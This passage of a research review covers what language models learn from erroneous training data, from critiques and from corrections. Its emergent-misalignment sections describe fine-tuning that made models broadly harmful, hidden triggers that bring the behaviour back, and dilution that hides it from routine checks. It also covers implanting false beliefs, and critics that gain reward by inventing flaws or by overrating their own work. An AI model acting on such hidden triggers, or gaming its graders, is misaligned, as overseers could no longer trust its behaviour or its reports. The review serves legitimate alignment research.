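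These gains are weak evidence about the effect of planted errors, because debugging was one task among many and "backtracking" in this dataset included working from an answer back to the original problem, which involves no mistake. Training on any material written by stronger models might have helped.

### Better corrections without better answers

A model can also get better at writing corrections without solving more problems. Beresnev and colleagues trained some of their Sudoku models three times on the failed attempts instead of once. These models chose better positions to return to, but usually solved fewer puzzles. Returning to the right position only helps if the model continues well from there, and the extra practice at returning may have made the models worse at continuing.

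Corrections helped most in a task where mistakes were unavoidable. Beresnev and colleagues trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model to find its way through a network of points while seeing only the exits from its current position. It succeeded 3.8% of the time after training on correct routes alone, and 76.5% after training that included failed routes. But the task marks each dead end, so the model had to learn where to go back to and hardly needed to detect mistakes.

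*Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) reports a small trial with two models in ordinary mathematics. GPT-5.6 Sol marked an error in each of a model's wrong solutions, and a teacher that could see the correct solution wrote a correction. Training on these examples steadily lowered the loss on corrections for new questions, so the model was learning to predict good corrections. But it did not reliably do better when it had to continue from an error by itself. The trial could easily have missed a modest benefit, because it had only 25 test questions for one model and 20 for the other, and the models already answered 86% to 92% of them correctly.

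## What models learn from wrong answers that nobody corrects

A correction trace contains both a mistake and its repair, so a model that improves after training on them may have benefited from either. Training on uncorrected wrong solutions helps separate the two, because it gives the model no deliberate practice in noticing or repairing mistakes. If this training also raises a model's scores, a gain from correction traces need not come from learning to check.

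To build a training set for reasoning, developers normally use a strong model to solve many problems, then keep only the solutions whose final answers match an answer key. Fine-tuning on the discarded solutions seems like a bad idea because it makes their wrong steps more probable.

### Wrong solutions that improved other subjects

Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, tried it anyway. They had Qwen3-8B solve mathematics problems and sorted its solutions by whether the final answer matched the key. They then fine-tuned five models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on the right solutions, the wrong ones, or a mixture. These are the average scores of one of them, Qwen2.5-7B:

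| Training data | Mathematics | General reasoning | Other reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0 | 44.5 | 43.0 |
| Right solutions | 53.5 | 51.4 | 51.0 |
| Wrong solutions | 53.5 | 66.2 | 55.4 |
| Mixture | 52.7 | 65.6 | 55.2 |

Across the five models, training on wrong solutions instead of right ones lowered mathematics scores by only 0.6 points, while raising general reasoning scores by 12 points and scores on the other tests by 4. Training on a mixture of the two did nearly as well as training on wrong solutions alone, so the weak results seem to come from training only on right solutions, and the other models may not have benefited from the errors themselves.

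Tian and colleagues' explanation is that right solutions resemble one another, and a model soon overfits to them. Wrong solutions vary more. When a model trained on right solutions, its loss dropped abruptly each time it started another pass through the data, whereas with wrong solutions the loss fell more gradually. The models trained on wrong solutions also produced more varied text. Tian and colleagues measured this by entropy, which depends on the probability $p(v)$ of each possible next token $v$:

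$$H = -\sum_v p(v) \log p(v)$$

On mathematics problems, the model trained on wrong solutions had an average next-token entropy of 1.01, compared with 0.75 for the model trained on right solutions. Entropy is 0 when only one token is possible, 0.69 when two are equally likely, and 1.10 when three are. The model trained on wrong solutions also wrote "wait", "maybe" and "but" more often. These words look like signs of self-checking, although the training texts had not been selected to teach it.

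However, the texts probably contained some checking, because Qwen3-8B was used as a thinking model, and these models often recheck their own steps, especially on hard problems.

Many of the "wrong" solutions may also have been right. Tian and colleagues had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, classify the errors in 3,660 wrong mathematics solutions. It put 2,599 of them (71%) under "evaluation system" and 27 under calculation. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (Di, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses the same categories and describes "evaluation system" as covering incorrect answer keys and answers that the grading program misread.

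In a second experiment, Tian and colleagues used solutions to MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. Only 23% of the errors fell into the "evaluation system" category, and the advantage of training on wrong solutions shrank outside the training subject, to 2.0 points on mathematics and 1.4 on the other tests. We would expect this smaller advantage if correct solutions to hard or badly marked problems produced much of the first result, but two experiments can't establish that they did.

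Some of the 12 points may come from learning to finish with a readable answer. Before any training, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.5% on a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question. Guessing would give about 10%, so the 0.5% score is a poor measure of the model's reasoning.

Tian and colleagues recommend keeping all the solutions and giving more weight to those the model is slow to learn. If $\Delta$ is the fall in a solution's loss since the previous pass, its weight is

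$$w = \alpha\,(1 - \sigma(\beta\Delta)),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants. Applied to the mixture, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's average from 52.7 to 55.2 on mathematics and from 65.6 to 67.3 on general reasoning. The method never uses the answer key, so it works whether or not the slow solutions are the wrong ones.

### A model's mistakes against a person's correct work

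Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, compared wrong solutions by a model with correct solutions by people. For each training problem, they had the 27-billion-parameter model Gemma-2-27B write 64 solutions, then picked one with the right answer and one with a wrong answer where they could. They fine-tuned smaller models on each kind:

| Test and model | Correct, by people | Right answer, by Gemma | Wrong answer, by Gemma |
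|---|---|---|---|
| School maths, Gemma-2-2B | 29% | 38% | 40% |
| School maths, Llama-3.1-8B | 39% | 58% | 59% |
| Competition maths, Gemma-2-2B | 17% | 23% | 19% |
| Competition maths, Gemma-2-9B | 30% | 34% | 32% |
| Short programs, Gemma-2-2B | 22% | 29% | 26% |
| Short programs, Llama-3.1-8B | 40% | 49% | 43% |
| Number puzzle, Gemma-2-2B | – | 36% | 16% |

Each figure is the model's highest accuracy during training, so gaps of a point or two mean little. But in every comparison, models trained on Gemma's wrong solutions reached higher accuracy than those trained on correct solutions written by people.

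Chandra and colleagues attribute this mainly to style. Text written by a model is closer to what another model would write, so it is easier to learn from. At the start of training, Gemma-2-2B's loss per token on the competition problems was 0.86 for human solutions and 0.58 for Gemma's wrong ones, equivalent to typical probabilities of 42% and 56% per token. Chandra and colleagues also had the large model reword the human solutions without changing their content. Training on the reworded solutions raised Gemma-2-9B from 30% to 37%, the best result for that model.

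The last two columns of the table are a fairer test of how errors affect training, because the same model wrote both sets of solutions. Models learned more from right answers on everything except school maths, where the two sets were about equal. The gap was largest on the number puzzle, Countdown, where one wrong operation ruins the result. Errors did reduce what models learned, but on the other tasks an unfamiliar style reduced it more.

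A solution's final answer doesn't always show whether its reasoning is sound. Chandra and colleagues read ten of Gemma's solutions with wrong answers and ten with right answers. Six of those with wrong answers had only minor problems, and four of those with right answers were fundamentally flawed. In one problem, the task is to find how many ways a student can choose four courses out of six if they must include English and at least one of algebra and geometry. A solution with the right answer, 9, counts three ways to take English, algebra "and another math course", a case it has already covered. It should have counted the ways to take English, algebra and two non-mathematical courses, of which there also happen to be three.

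To test how much error a model tolerates, Chandra and colleagues asked the large model for completely flawed solutions, with invented formulas and false lemmas. They mixed these with its solutions that had reached the right answer and trained Gemma-2-2B on the result. Its accuracy on competition maths was 23% with no flawed solutions, 18% when a quarter of the data was flawed, 14% at half, 12% at three quarters, and 8% when all of it was flawed. Before this training, the model had scored 12%. Models evidently absorb uncorrected errors, as the research on people suggested they would, but a few mistakes in otherwise sound work do much less damage than reasoning that is wrong throughout.

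### Errors made to be convincing

Di and colleagues also work with wrong solutions, but they tell the model which solutions are wrong. They use direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model on pairs of answers to the same question. In each pair, one answer is the chosen one, $y_w$, and the other is the rejected one, $y_l$. The loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right]\right),$$

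where $\pi$ is the probability that the model assigns to an answer and $\pi_0$ is the probability it assigned before this training. The loss falls when the chosen answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. The model gets no explanation of the error and no repair of that particular solution, but it does get a verdict.

The rejected answers come from a generator that Di and colleagues trained to be wrong in a convincing way. They first trained a scoring model on pairs of right and wrong solutions until it could tell them apart. Then they trained the generator by reinforcement learning with this reward:

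$$r = \begin{cases} 1 + \lambda_r q + \lambda_c c & \text{if the answer is wrong} \\ \lambda_c c & \text{if the answer is right} \\ -1 & \text{if the format is broken} \end{cases}$$

Here $q$ is the scoring model's score for the solution, $c$ is another model's rating of the solution's coherence, and $\lambda_r$ and $\lambda_c$ are constants. The generator gets the highest reward for a wrong answer that the scoring model rates highly. The penalty for a broken format stops the generator from using shortcuts such as leaving the final answer blank. In one example, a generated wrong solution scored 3.34, slightly more than the correct solution's 3.21, while an ordinary wrong solution scored −3.13. The generator's errors were mostly false facts or misapplied theorems in otherwise orderly arguments, whereas ordinary wrong solutions more often had faulty logic.

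Di and colleagues tested the method on three models that had already been through reinforcement learning on mathematics. These are their averages over seven tests:

| Further training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.4 | 32.1 | 24.5 |
| Fine-tuning on wrong solutions | 37.9 | 31.9 | 23.4 |
| Pairs with ordinary errors | 38.9 | 28.3 | 24.0 |
| Pairs with convincing errors | 39.9 | 32.7 | 24.8 |

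All three models did better after training on convincing errors than on ordinary ones, but they scored only 0.2 to 0.6 points higher than with no further training. The abstract gives an average improvement of 2.03% over models trained by reinforcement learning. In the table, however, the 7-billion-parameter model scores 2.03 points higher than with fine-tuning on wrong solutions, and 0.46 points higher than with reinforcement learning alone.

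A separate test supports the idea that plausibility matters. Di and colleagues trained a generator without the scoring model's output in its reward, then used its errors to train the original Qwen2.5-7B. The model's average mathematics score fell from 33.3 to 32.3, whereas errors from the generator trained with the full reward raised it to 34.5. They also cite Hamdan and Yuret (2025), who found that a model learns much more from near misses than from random wrong answers. Programming students, by contrast, gained nothing from subtle errors they failed to notice. A model trained on pairs doesn't have to notice the error, because the pair identifies the wrong solution.

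The table's second row uses Tian and colleagues' method, so it partly tests their claim. Plain fine-tuning on wrong solutions lowered the mathematics average of all three models. On the two tests from other subjects, the average rose for two models and fell for the third. Any benefit of wrong solutions for other subjects looks much smaller in models that have already had reinforcement learning.

### Bad advice that spreads

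These experiments all measured accuracy, but flawed training data can also change how a model behaves on unrelated questions. In 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer coding requests with insecure code without warning the user. In conversations unrelated to programming, the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. They called this emergent misalignment. Training on secure answers to the same requests did not cause it. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in one open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

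Wrong answers in other subjects can cause the same broad misalignment as insecure code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. For each question, it also wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on either kind of wrong answer in any of the subjects made it broadly misaligned, but fine-tuning on correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on wrong car advice suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme.

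Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. The difference is partly due to scoring, because models trained on obvious errors more often gave absurd replies, which Wang and colleagues counted as incoherent rather than misaligned. The result is still a concern for people who plant errors in mathematics solutions, because they often do so by asking a language model for subtle mistakes.

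Wang and colleagues explain the spread by noting that a model's original training text contains many kinds of speakers, some of them malicious or sarcastic. A model that becomes more like such a speaker assigns a higher probability to bad advice, which lowers its loss on the wrong answers. But such speakers also say other objectionable things. To test this explanation, they used a tool that breaks the model's internal activity into separate features, and found one that is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening this feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

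In mixtures of correct and wrong answers, subtly wrong health advice caused mild misalignment when it made up 25% of the data, whereas insecure code had to make up 75%. The length of training also matters. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reproduced the GPT-4o result and tested 12 open models. Misalignment appeared after the models had nearly finished learning the narrow task, so stopping early often avoided it. In 67% of cases with medical data, stopping early kept the model from becoming untruthful in general.

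Wang and colleagues also undid most of the damage from insecure code with 120 examples of secure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives a reason to be careful with such results. In its experiments, a few good examples also seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once, but this was largely because the responses differed in length. When the lengths were matched, the models could become misaligned and recover repeatedly.

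### Honest mistakes and deliberate ones

The wrong answers in Wang and colleagues' main experiments came from a model that could answer correctly but was instructed to give wrong answers. For comparison, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on mistakes people had made naturally, including 5,039 poor answers to mathematics questions and 6,000 insecure functions from real software. Some of these models gave misaligned answers, but only once their writing had started to become incoherent. Among models that were still coherent, fewer than 1% of answers were misaligned.

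Training on correct human data had almost the same effect as training on flawed human data, and the feature linked to dubious characters was not very active after either. Wang and colleagues conclude that this effect is probably different from emergent misalignment and caused by training on text unlike the model's own. They do not rule out that human data could cause emergent misalignment, particularly if the data is more clearly malicious.

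The accuracy experiments show a similar divide. Tian and colleagues' wrong solutions and the wrong-answer solutions in *Shape of Thought* came from models attempting to answer correctly, and training on them helped. The solutions that lowered Gemma-2-2B's score below its untrained level came from a model told to produce flawed reasoning, but they also contained far more errors. To separate the effects of intent and severity, researchers would need to compare unintentional and deliberate errors that are equally severe.

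Harmful intent also can't fully explain emergent misalignment. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) caused a milder form of it by training GPT-4.1 to express unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for solos on an out-of-tune recorder. These answers are neither dangerous nor false, but Tan and colleagues suggest that the model associates them with malice.

The safest reading is that the origin of planted errors matters when nobody corrects them. A correction trace may avoid the problem, though none of these experiments tested that. In such a trace the speaker goes on to reject the error, and a speaker who corrects mistakes is not malicious.

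### Declaring the flaw

In a further control, Betley's group kept the insecure code the same but changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. The broad misalignment largely disappeared. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) gives the original interpretation, which is that the request explains the code without any need to assume bad intentions.

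Tan and colleagues turned this into a general technique. They put an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour in front of every training example, then leave it out when the model is in use. In one test, they trained GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers written in capital letters. When the training examples began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, still often in capitals. When they trained on insecure code, adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the examples almost eliminated the broad misalignment.

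The instruction has to describe the behaviour. An instruction describing code with "a subtle error of some sort" worked, while a similar one that didn't mention errors had no effect. Tan and colleagues think the instruction works by making the flawed text less surprising. Text that is already probable adds little to the loss, so training changes the model less. In a parallel paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers and colleagues, 2025), the instructions that best brought out the bad behaviour before training also tended to suppress it best afterwards, which fits this explanation.

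Declaring a flaw does not necessarily stop the model from learning it. Tan and colleagues' models still wrote insecure code when the instruction was absent, even though they were no longer broadly misaligned, possibly because the instruction had mentioned malice and not insecure code. This is a serious limitation for a developer who wants a model to make fewer mistakes, since a general warning may prevent broad misalignment without preventing the mistakes.

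Related experiments show that models readily learn false claims that nobody marks as false. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes fine-tuning models on invented documents that present a false claim as true. The models often treated plausible claims, such as that children dream in black and white, much like real knowledge. Claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as a wrong law of gravity, took hold less firmly.

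In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained a model on documents about thousands of false claims, with each claim stated in a special tag before its document. They also included some true claims so that the tag would not become a sign of falsehood. They were assuming that a model can learn to discount whatever follows a consistent marker. When they then put new false claims in the tag, the model answered simple questions as if these were its own knowledge 86% of the time, compared with 9% before training. But their documents, like Anthropic's, present the claims as true, so neither experiment measures how well a plain label such as "this is false" would work.

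A model trained on flaws that were declared as deliberate can still give misaligned answers when a question resembles its training requests. Dubiński and colleagues retrained GPT-4.1 on insecure code that users had requested for teaching. The model seemed harmless on ordinary questions, but when the questions were worded like the training requests, with talk of preparing class materials, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned. GPT-4o hardly showed the effect, at 0.3%.

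Other instructions can also bring the behaviour back, including some with the opposite meaning. Tan and colleagues found that "You write secure code" could make their models misaligned again. According to *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), the instructions that do this most strongly put the model into an internal state close to the one the training instruction produces, and this closeness predicts the effect better than similarity in wording does.

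Diluting the bad data can hide the problem in the same way. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when the code made up 90% of the data, the model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When they asked for answers formatted as a Python string, a model whose training data was only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time. A developer who checks a model only with ordinary questions would miss this misalignment.

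The effect was weaker in some models when the flawed answers were their own. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on confidently wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that declared them wrong. When they later repeated that instruction, 21.6% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. Under instructions that were similar or opposite in meaning, the version trained on its own answers showed no misalignment. DeepSeek-V3.1 was also much less misaligned after training on its own wrong answers, but Qwen3-32B was not.

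## Training models to write critiques

A model trained on uncorrected wrong answers is not shown what is wrong with them. Critic training adds this information by teaching a model to write critiques. The critic is given a task and an answer, and it writes a critique naming the answer's flaws. A good critic could check another model's work, help people check it, or become better at reviewing its own.

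### Where the reward comes from

Developers can train a critic by supervised fine-tuning on critiques that people or a stronger model have written. In reinforcement learning the critic writes its own critiques, and something has to score them. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) compares three rewards, all of which come from a judge model:

- **Critique quality.** The judge rates the critique by itself, for example on how specific it is.
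- **Improvement.** A model revises its answer after reading the critique, and the judge compares the two versions without seeing the critique. A better revision earns 1, an equally good one 0.5 and a worse one 0.
- **Both together.** The judge reads everything and rates whether the critique found a real weakness and the revision fixed it.

A judge that rates only the critique may reward a convincing description of a flaw that isn't there. If the judge instead compares only the first and second answers, it may reward a useless critique, because the second answer can be better by chance.

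Planted errors give the reward a firmer basis, because a person or a program can check whether the critique names the known flaw.

### CriticGPT

The best-known experiment of this kind is CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that OpenAI trained to review Python code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe the procedure:

1. A contractor took code that ChatGPT had written, added a subtle bug, and described the bug as if reporting it in a code review.
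2. The contractor ran an existing critic on the code three times, to confirm that it missed the bug at least once.
3. The contractor compared four critiques of the buggy code, three by models and one made from the contractor's own description. For each critique, the contractor rated whether it caught the planted bug, whether it missed other serious problems, whether it contained nitpicks or invented problems, and how good it was overall.
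4. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the overall ratings, then used reinforcement learning to make the critic write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

The final reward therefore predicted human opinion and did not directly check for the planted bug. The planted bug served to make those opinions more reliable. Raters often disagreed about critiques of ordinary flawed code, where they had to verify obscure claims and notice what a critique had left out. They agreed more when they had a description of a planted bug. Critics trained only on unmodified code did much worse on both natural and planted bugs, although GPT-4, not people, judged that comparison.

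In one example, a user asks for a function that opens files only inside the folder "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checks whether the file's path starts with "/safedir", so it would also open files in a folder called "/safedir2". CriticGPT points this out, but it also criticizes the function for opening files only for reading, which isn't really a vulnerability.

CriticGPT caught far more planted bugs than the contractors who reviewed the same code. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. Raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. Ordinary ChatGPT also caught more bugs than the contractors, but critic training increased the number considerably. McAleese and colleagues estimate that catching as many bugs without it would have taken about 30 times as much pretraining compute.

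The natural bugs in the evaluation were mistakes by ChatGPT that a human rater had already noticed. On these bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 62.8% of the time, and to ChatGPT's 62.7% of the time. The lead over people is smaller partly because a bug that one person has found is easier for the next person to find.

CriticGPT also seems to have adapted to planted bugs in particular. Before OpenAI added a search step, it tended to leave out kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs, and its critiques of natural bugs could be less complete than ChatGPT's. But ChatGPT had trained for longer. Compared with a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training, CriticGPT caught more natural bugs and made fewer spurious claims. Training on planted bugs helped CriticGPT find another model's natural bugs, though less than the headline result suggests.

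McAleese and colleagues found that critiques from an early version of their critic made no significant difference when contractors judged solutions to the hardest problems, which were competition programming problems. The contractors saw one right and one wrong solution to a problem, each with a critique, and had 20 minutes to pick the right one without running the code.

### Catching more and inventing more

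A critique with more comments is more likely to include the real bug. It is also more likely to include an invented one. McAleese and colleagues controlled this trade-off by generating 28 candidate critiques for each piece of code and choosing the one with the highest value of

$$R + \lambda n.$$

Critiques are ranked by $R + \lambda n$, where $R$ is the reward model's score, $n$ is the number of passages the critique comments on, and $\lambda$ is the amount added for each comment. Suppose one critique has two comments and a score of 1.0, and another has five comments and a score of 0.7. With $\lambda = 0.05$, the shorter critique has the higher total, 1.10 to 0.95. With $\lambda = 0.15$, the longer one does, 1.45 to 1.30. OpenAI could make the critic more cautious or more thorough by changing $\lambda$, without retraining it.

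At every setting, CriticGPT invented many more problems than human reviewers did, though fewer than ChatGPT. Contractors who edited its critiques removed some of the invented problems and kept the critiques about as complete. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance between completeness and invented problems would be best for training other models.

False alarms also complicate CriticGPT's most striking result. The model reviewed ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called flawless, most of which contained no code. When it reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. CriticGPT evidently found real mistakes outside code, the subject it was trained on. But the 24% covers only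 answers it had flagged, and some reviewers may have accepted a persuasive critique of a sound answer.

### Learning mathematics by writing critiques

Critic training can also serve a different purpose. Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, trained models to write critiques in order to make them better at solving problems. They took 50,000 questions and answers from educational websites, about two thirds of them in mathematics, and had GPT-4o critique each answer. GPT-4o judged 56% of the answers correct. If $x$ is the question, $y$ the answer and $c$ the critique, the loss is

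$$L = -\log P(c \mid x, y).$$

The model learns to predict the critique, but not the answer, so it gets no practice in writing the errors. On tests it receives only a question and answers it directly. These are the averages over six mathematics tests:

| Training data | DeepSeek-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.3 | 37.4 | 37.8 |
| Website answers | 16.1 | 20.2 | 35.1 |
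| Website answers that GPT-4o approved | 21.8 | 38.2 | 40.4 |
| GPT-4o's own answers | 24.0 | 36.8 | 50.4 |
| GPT-4o's critiques | 27.5 | 48.6 | 57.1 |

Training models to write critiques beat the best alternative by 3.5, 10.4 and 6.7 points, rounded to "4–10%" in the abstract. The averages are somewhat noisy because a test with only 30 questions counts as much as the large ones.

GPT-4o's critiques often explain how to solve the problem, so a model trained on them also learns some of GPT-4o's mathematics. The fairest comparison is therefore with a model trained on GPT-4o's own answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 12.6 points from training on the answers, about two thirds of the 19.3 points it gained from the critiques. For DeepSeek-Math-7B, the gain from the answers was about half the gain from the critiques. Qwen2.5-7B gained nothing from the answers but 11 points from the critiques.

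In further tests with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the average score fell from 57.1 to 52.0 when the weaker GPT-4o mini wrote the critiques. The quality of the teacher therefore matters, but 52.0 is still slightly above the score from imitating the stronger teacher's answers. A set of shorter critiques gave 55.2, so length explains little of the advantage over imitation. Critiques of the model's own answers gave 55.1, which doesn't support the prediction that a model learns more from its own errors. However, the experiment measured how well the model solved problems, not how well it found mistakes.

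The critiques were far from perfect. Wang and colleagues read 50 of them and found inaccuracies in about 20%. In one case, the solution gives the roots of $\frac{43}{5}x^2 + 5x + \frac{28}{5}$ as

$$x = \frac{-5 \pm i\sqrt{4191}}{86},$$

and GPT-4o approved it. The −5 should be −25. Wang and colleagues noticed that the answer was wrong, but the correction they published is wrong as well, because it keeps an arithmetic slip from earlier in the solution.

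### What the critique adds

Kapusuzoglu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement*, repeated the comparison between critiques and answers with other models, and got the opposite result. They also tested a method of their own. The student model answers a question, a teacher model critiques the answer, and the teacher then writes a revised answer. The student trains to predict the revised answer $\hat{y}$ after reading the question, its own answer $y'$ and the critique:

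$$L = -\log P(\hat{y} \mid x, y', c)$$

The student therefore learns from critiques without learning to write them. On tests it sees only the question. These are the averages over five mathematics tests, with a larger model from the same family as the teacher:

| The student learns to write | LLaMA-3.1-8B | S1.1-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no further training) | 41.3 | 39.7 |
| The teacher's answers | 43.7 | 41.7 |
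| The teacher's critiques | 41.5 | 38.9 |
| Revised answers, after reading critiques | 46.9 | 46.1 |

The paper reports an average score of 35.4 for S1.1-3B without further training, but the five individual scores average 39.7. Measured against 39.7, learning to write critiques made the small model slightly worse.

The difference from Wang and colleagues' result probably comes from both the teacher and the student. When LLaMA-3.1-8B trained on GPT-4o's critiques instead, its average rose to 43.5, about the same as when it imitated the LLaMA teacher's answers. The teacher also mattered for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which averaged 48.9 after training on GPT-4o's critiques but 42.2 after training on those of a weaker model, S1.1-32B. (The printed average is 46.9, which again doesn't match the individual scores.) The teacher mattered much less for learning from revised answers, where the averages were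 50.4 with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 49.0 with S1.1-32B.

LLaMA-3.1-8B had also learned to follow instructions beforehand, and training it to write critiques weakened that ability. Its score on a test of following instructions fell from 76.9% to 55.6%. Wang and colleagues saw an improvement on the same test, but they started from a model that had not been trained to follow instructions and so had little of that ability to lose.

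Neither comparison separates the critique from the mathematics that comes with it. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues did so in a smaller experiment with about 10,000 problems. Three groups of models trained on the same student answers and the same revised answers, and only the critique between them differed. Each figure is the average of three training runs:

| Critique shown in training | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 |
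|---|---|---|---|
| About the student's actual error | 55.5% | 31.7% | 12.2% |
| The same general text every time | 54.0% | 26.7% | 7.8% |
| About a different problem | 53.3% | 18.3% | 6.7% |

This is the best evidence that the content of a critique matters. The effect is modest on MATH-500, the largest test. It looks bigger on the two competitions, but AIME has only 30 questions, so the first two rows differ there by little more than one question.

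The result agrees with the finding that students learn more from flawed examples when someone explains the error. Every model in this experiment saw a flawed answer and a good one, much like students whose only feedback is the correct answer, and a specific explanation still helped. An explanation of an error from a different answer was worse than an empty remark. The size of the gain suggests that the teacher's revised answer accounts for much of the improvement.

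Including correct answers in the training data also seems to help. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues got better results when half of the student answers were right than when all of them were wrong.

### Reviewing one's own answers

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B to write critiques, then had it solve problems, critique its own solutions, and try again if it found fault. Its accuracy on the MATH test fell from 78.8% to 77.2% when it did all this in one pass, and to 77.9% when it wrote the critique separately. Accuracy also fell in the other two settings they compared.

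The model approved some of its own wrong answers and rejected some right ones. When asked how many pairs a person can form from four bowls and four glasses, it approved its wrong answer, 1, and in another attempt rejected the right answer, 16. Training on 50,000 critiques had made the model much better at mathematics, but its critiques of its own work were still not useful.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Double-Checker*, had more success with only 1,730 training examples. They trained two thinking models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Some examples show ordinary solutions, and the others show a solution followed by a critique and, if the solution was wrong, a successful revision. Two stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, supplied the solutions, critiques and revisions. Their input for each critique included whether the answer was right. The errors therefore occurred naturally,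 but they came from the stronger models rather than the models being trained.

In use, the trained model critiques its own answer and writes a new one, and it stops when it judges an answer correct or reaches a limit. The limit was three rounds for the smaller model and one for the larger. These are the averages over five tests:

| Training | 7B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1 | 64.3 |
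| Solutions to the same problems, without critiques | 53.9 | 71.6 |
| Double-Checker | 61.9 | 75.4 |

The smaller model's gain is partly misleading. On GPQA, a science test with four options per question, the model scored 20.7% before training, below the 25% expected from guessing. Double-Checker raised this to 44.4%, but some of that increase may come from the model learning to finish with a readable answer. On the four mathematics tests alone, Double-Checker's lead over training without critiques is about 5 points, down from 8 across all the tests.

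After training, the 7B model scored 57.3% on AIME 2024 with its first answers, hardly more than the 56.7% it scored before. One round of review raised this to 62.7%, and later rounds raised it to about 66%. The untrained model improved by only 2 points when it read its earlier answer and tried again, so a second attempt alone doesn't explain the gain. The 32B model's first answers improved from 72.1% to 77.7%, and reviewing added only 2 points more. The small model seems to have learned to review its answers, while the large one mainly learned to give better first answers.

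Xu and colleagues' training examples combined each critique with a new solution, but Wang and colleagues' did not. This may be why Xu and colleagues' model could use its own critiques and Wang and colleagues' model couldn't, though the two projects also started with very different models.

### Rewarding only flaws that exist

Reinforcement learning can train a critic without a teacher to imitate, but a simple reward leaves a loophole. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, found one when they trained a critic of mathematical proofs, which they call a verifier. Experts gave each training proof a score $s$ of 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it had minor errors, and 0 if it was fundamentally flawed. The verifier wrote an analysis and its own score $s'$, and earned

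$$R = 1 - |s' - s|,$$

provided that it kept to the required format. The flaws were natural errors in proofs by another DeepSeek model, and the experts' scores did not record what they were.

With this reward, a verifier that gives a bad proof a score of 0 earns full marks even if every flaw in its analysis is imaginary. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts rate the analyses too, and trained a second critic, the meta-verifier, to predict those ratings. It checks whether the reported flaws exist and whether they justify the score. The verifier's new reward was

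$$R = (1 - |s' - s|) \times q,$$

where $q$ is the meta-verifier's rating of the analysis. An invented flaw now costs the verifier its reward even when the score is right.

The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed equally accurate. The meta-verifier was used to measure this improvement, so some of it may come from the verifier learning to write analyses that the meta-verifier rates highly. But the meta-verifier's task is easier than the verifier's, because checking a reported flaw is easier than finding one.

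Shao and colleagues also found that a model that wrote proofs tended to call its own work correct even where the verifier easily found flaws. They changed its reward so that honest self-assessment paid. The model wrote a proof and then an analysis of that proof, and earned

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1 - |s' - s|)\,q,$$

where $s$ is now the verifier's score for the proof and $s'$ is the model's own. This gives the following rewards if the analysis is sound wherever the score is right:

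| Proof | The model's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1.00 |
| Correct | 0 | 0.76 |
| Fundamentally flawed | 0 | 0.24 |
| Fundamentally flawed | 1 | 0 |

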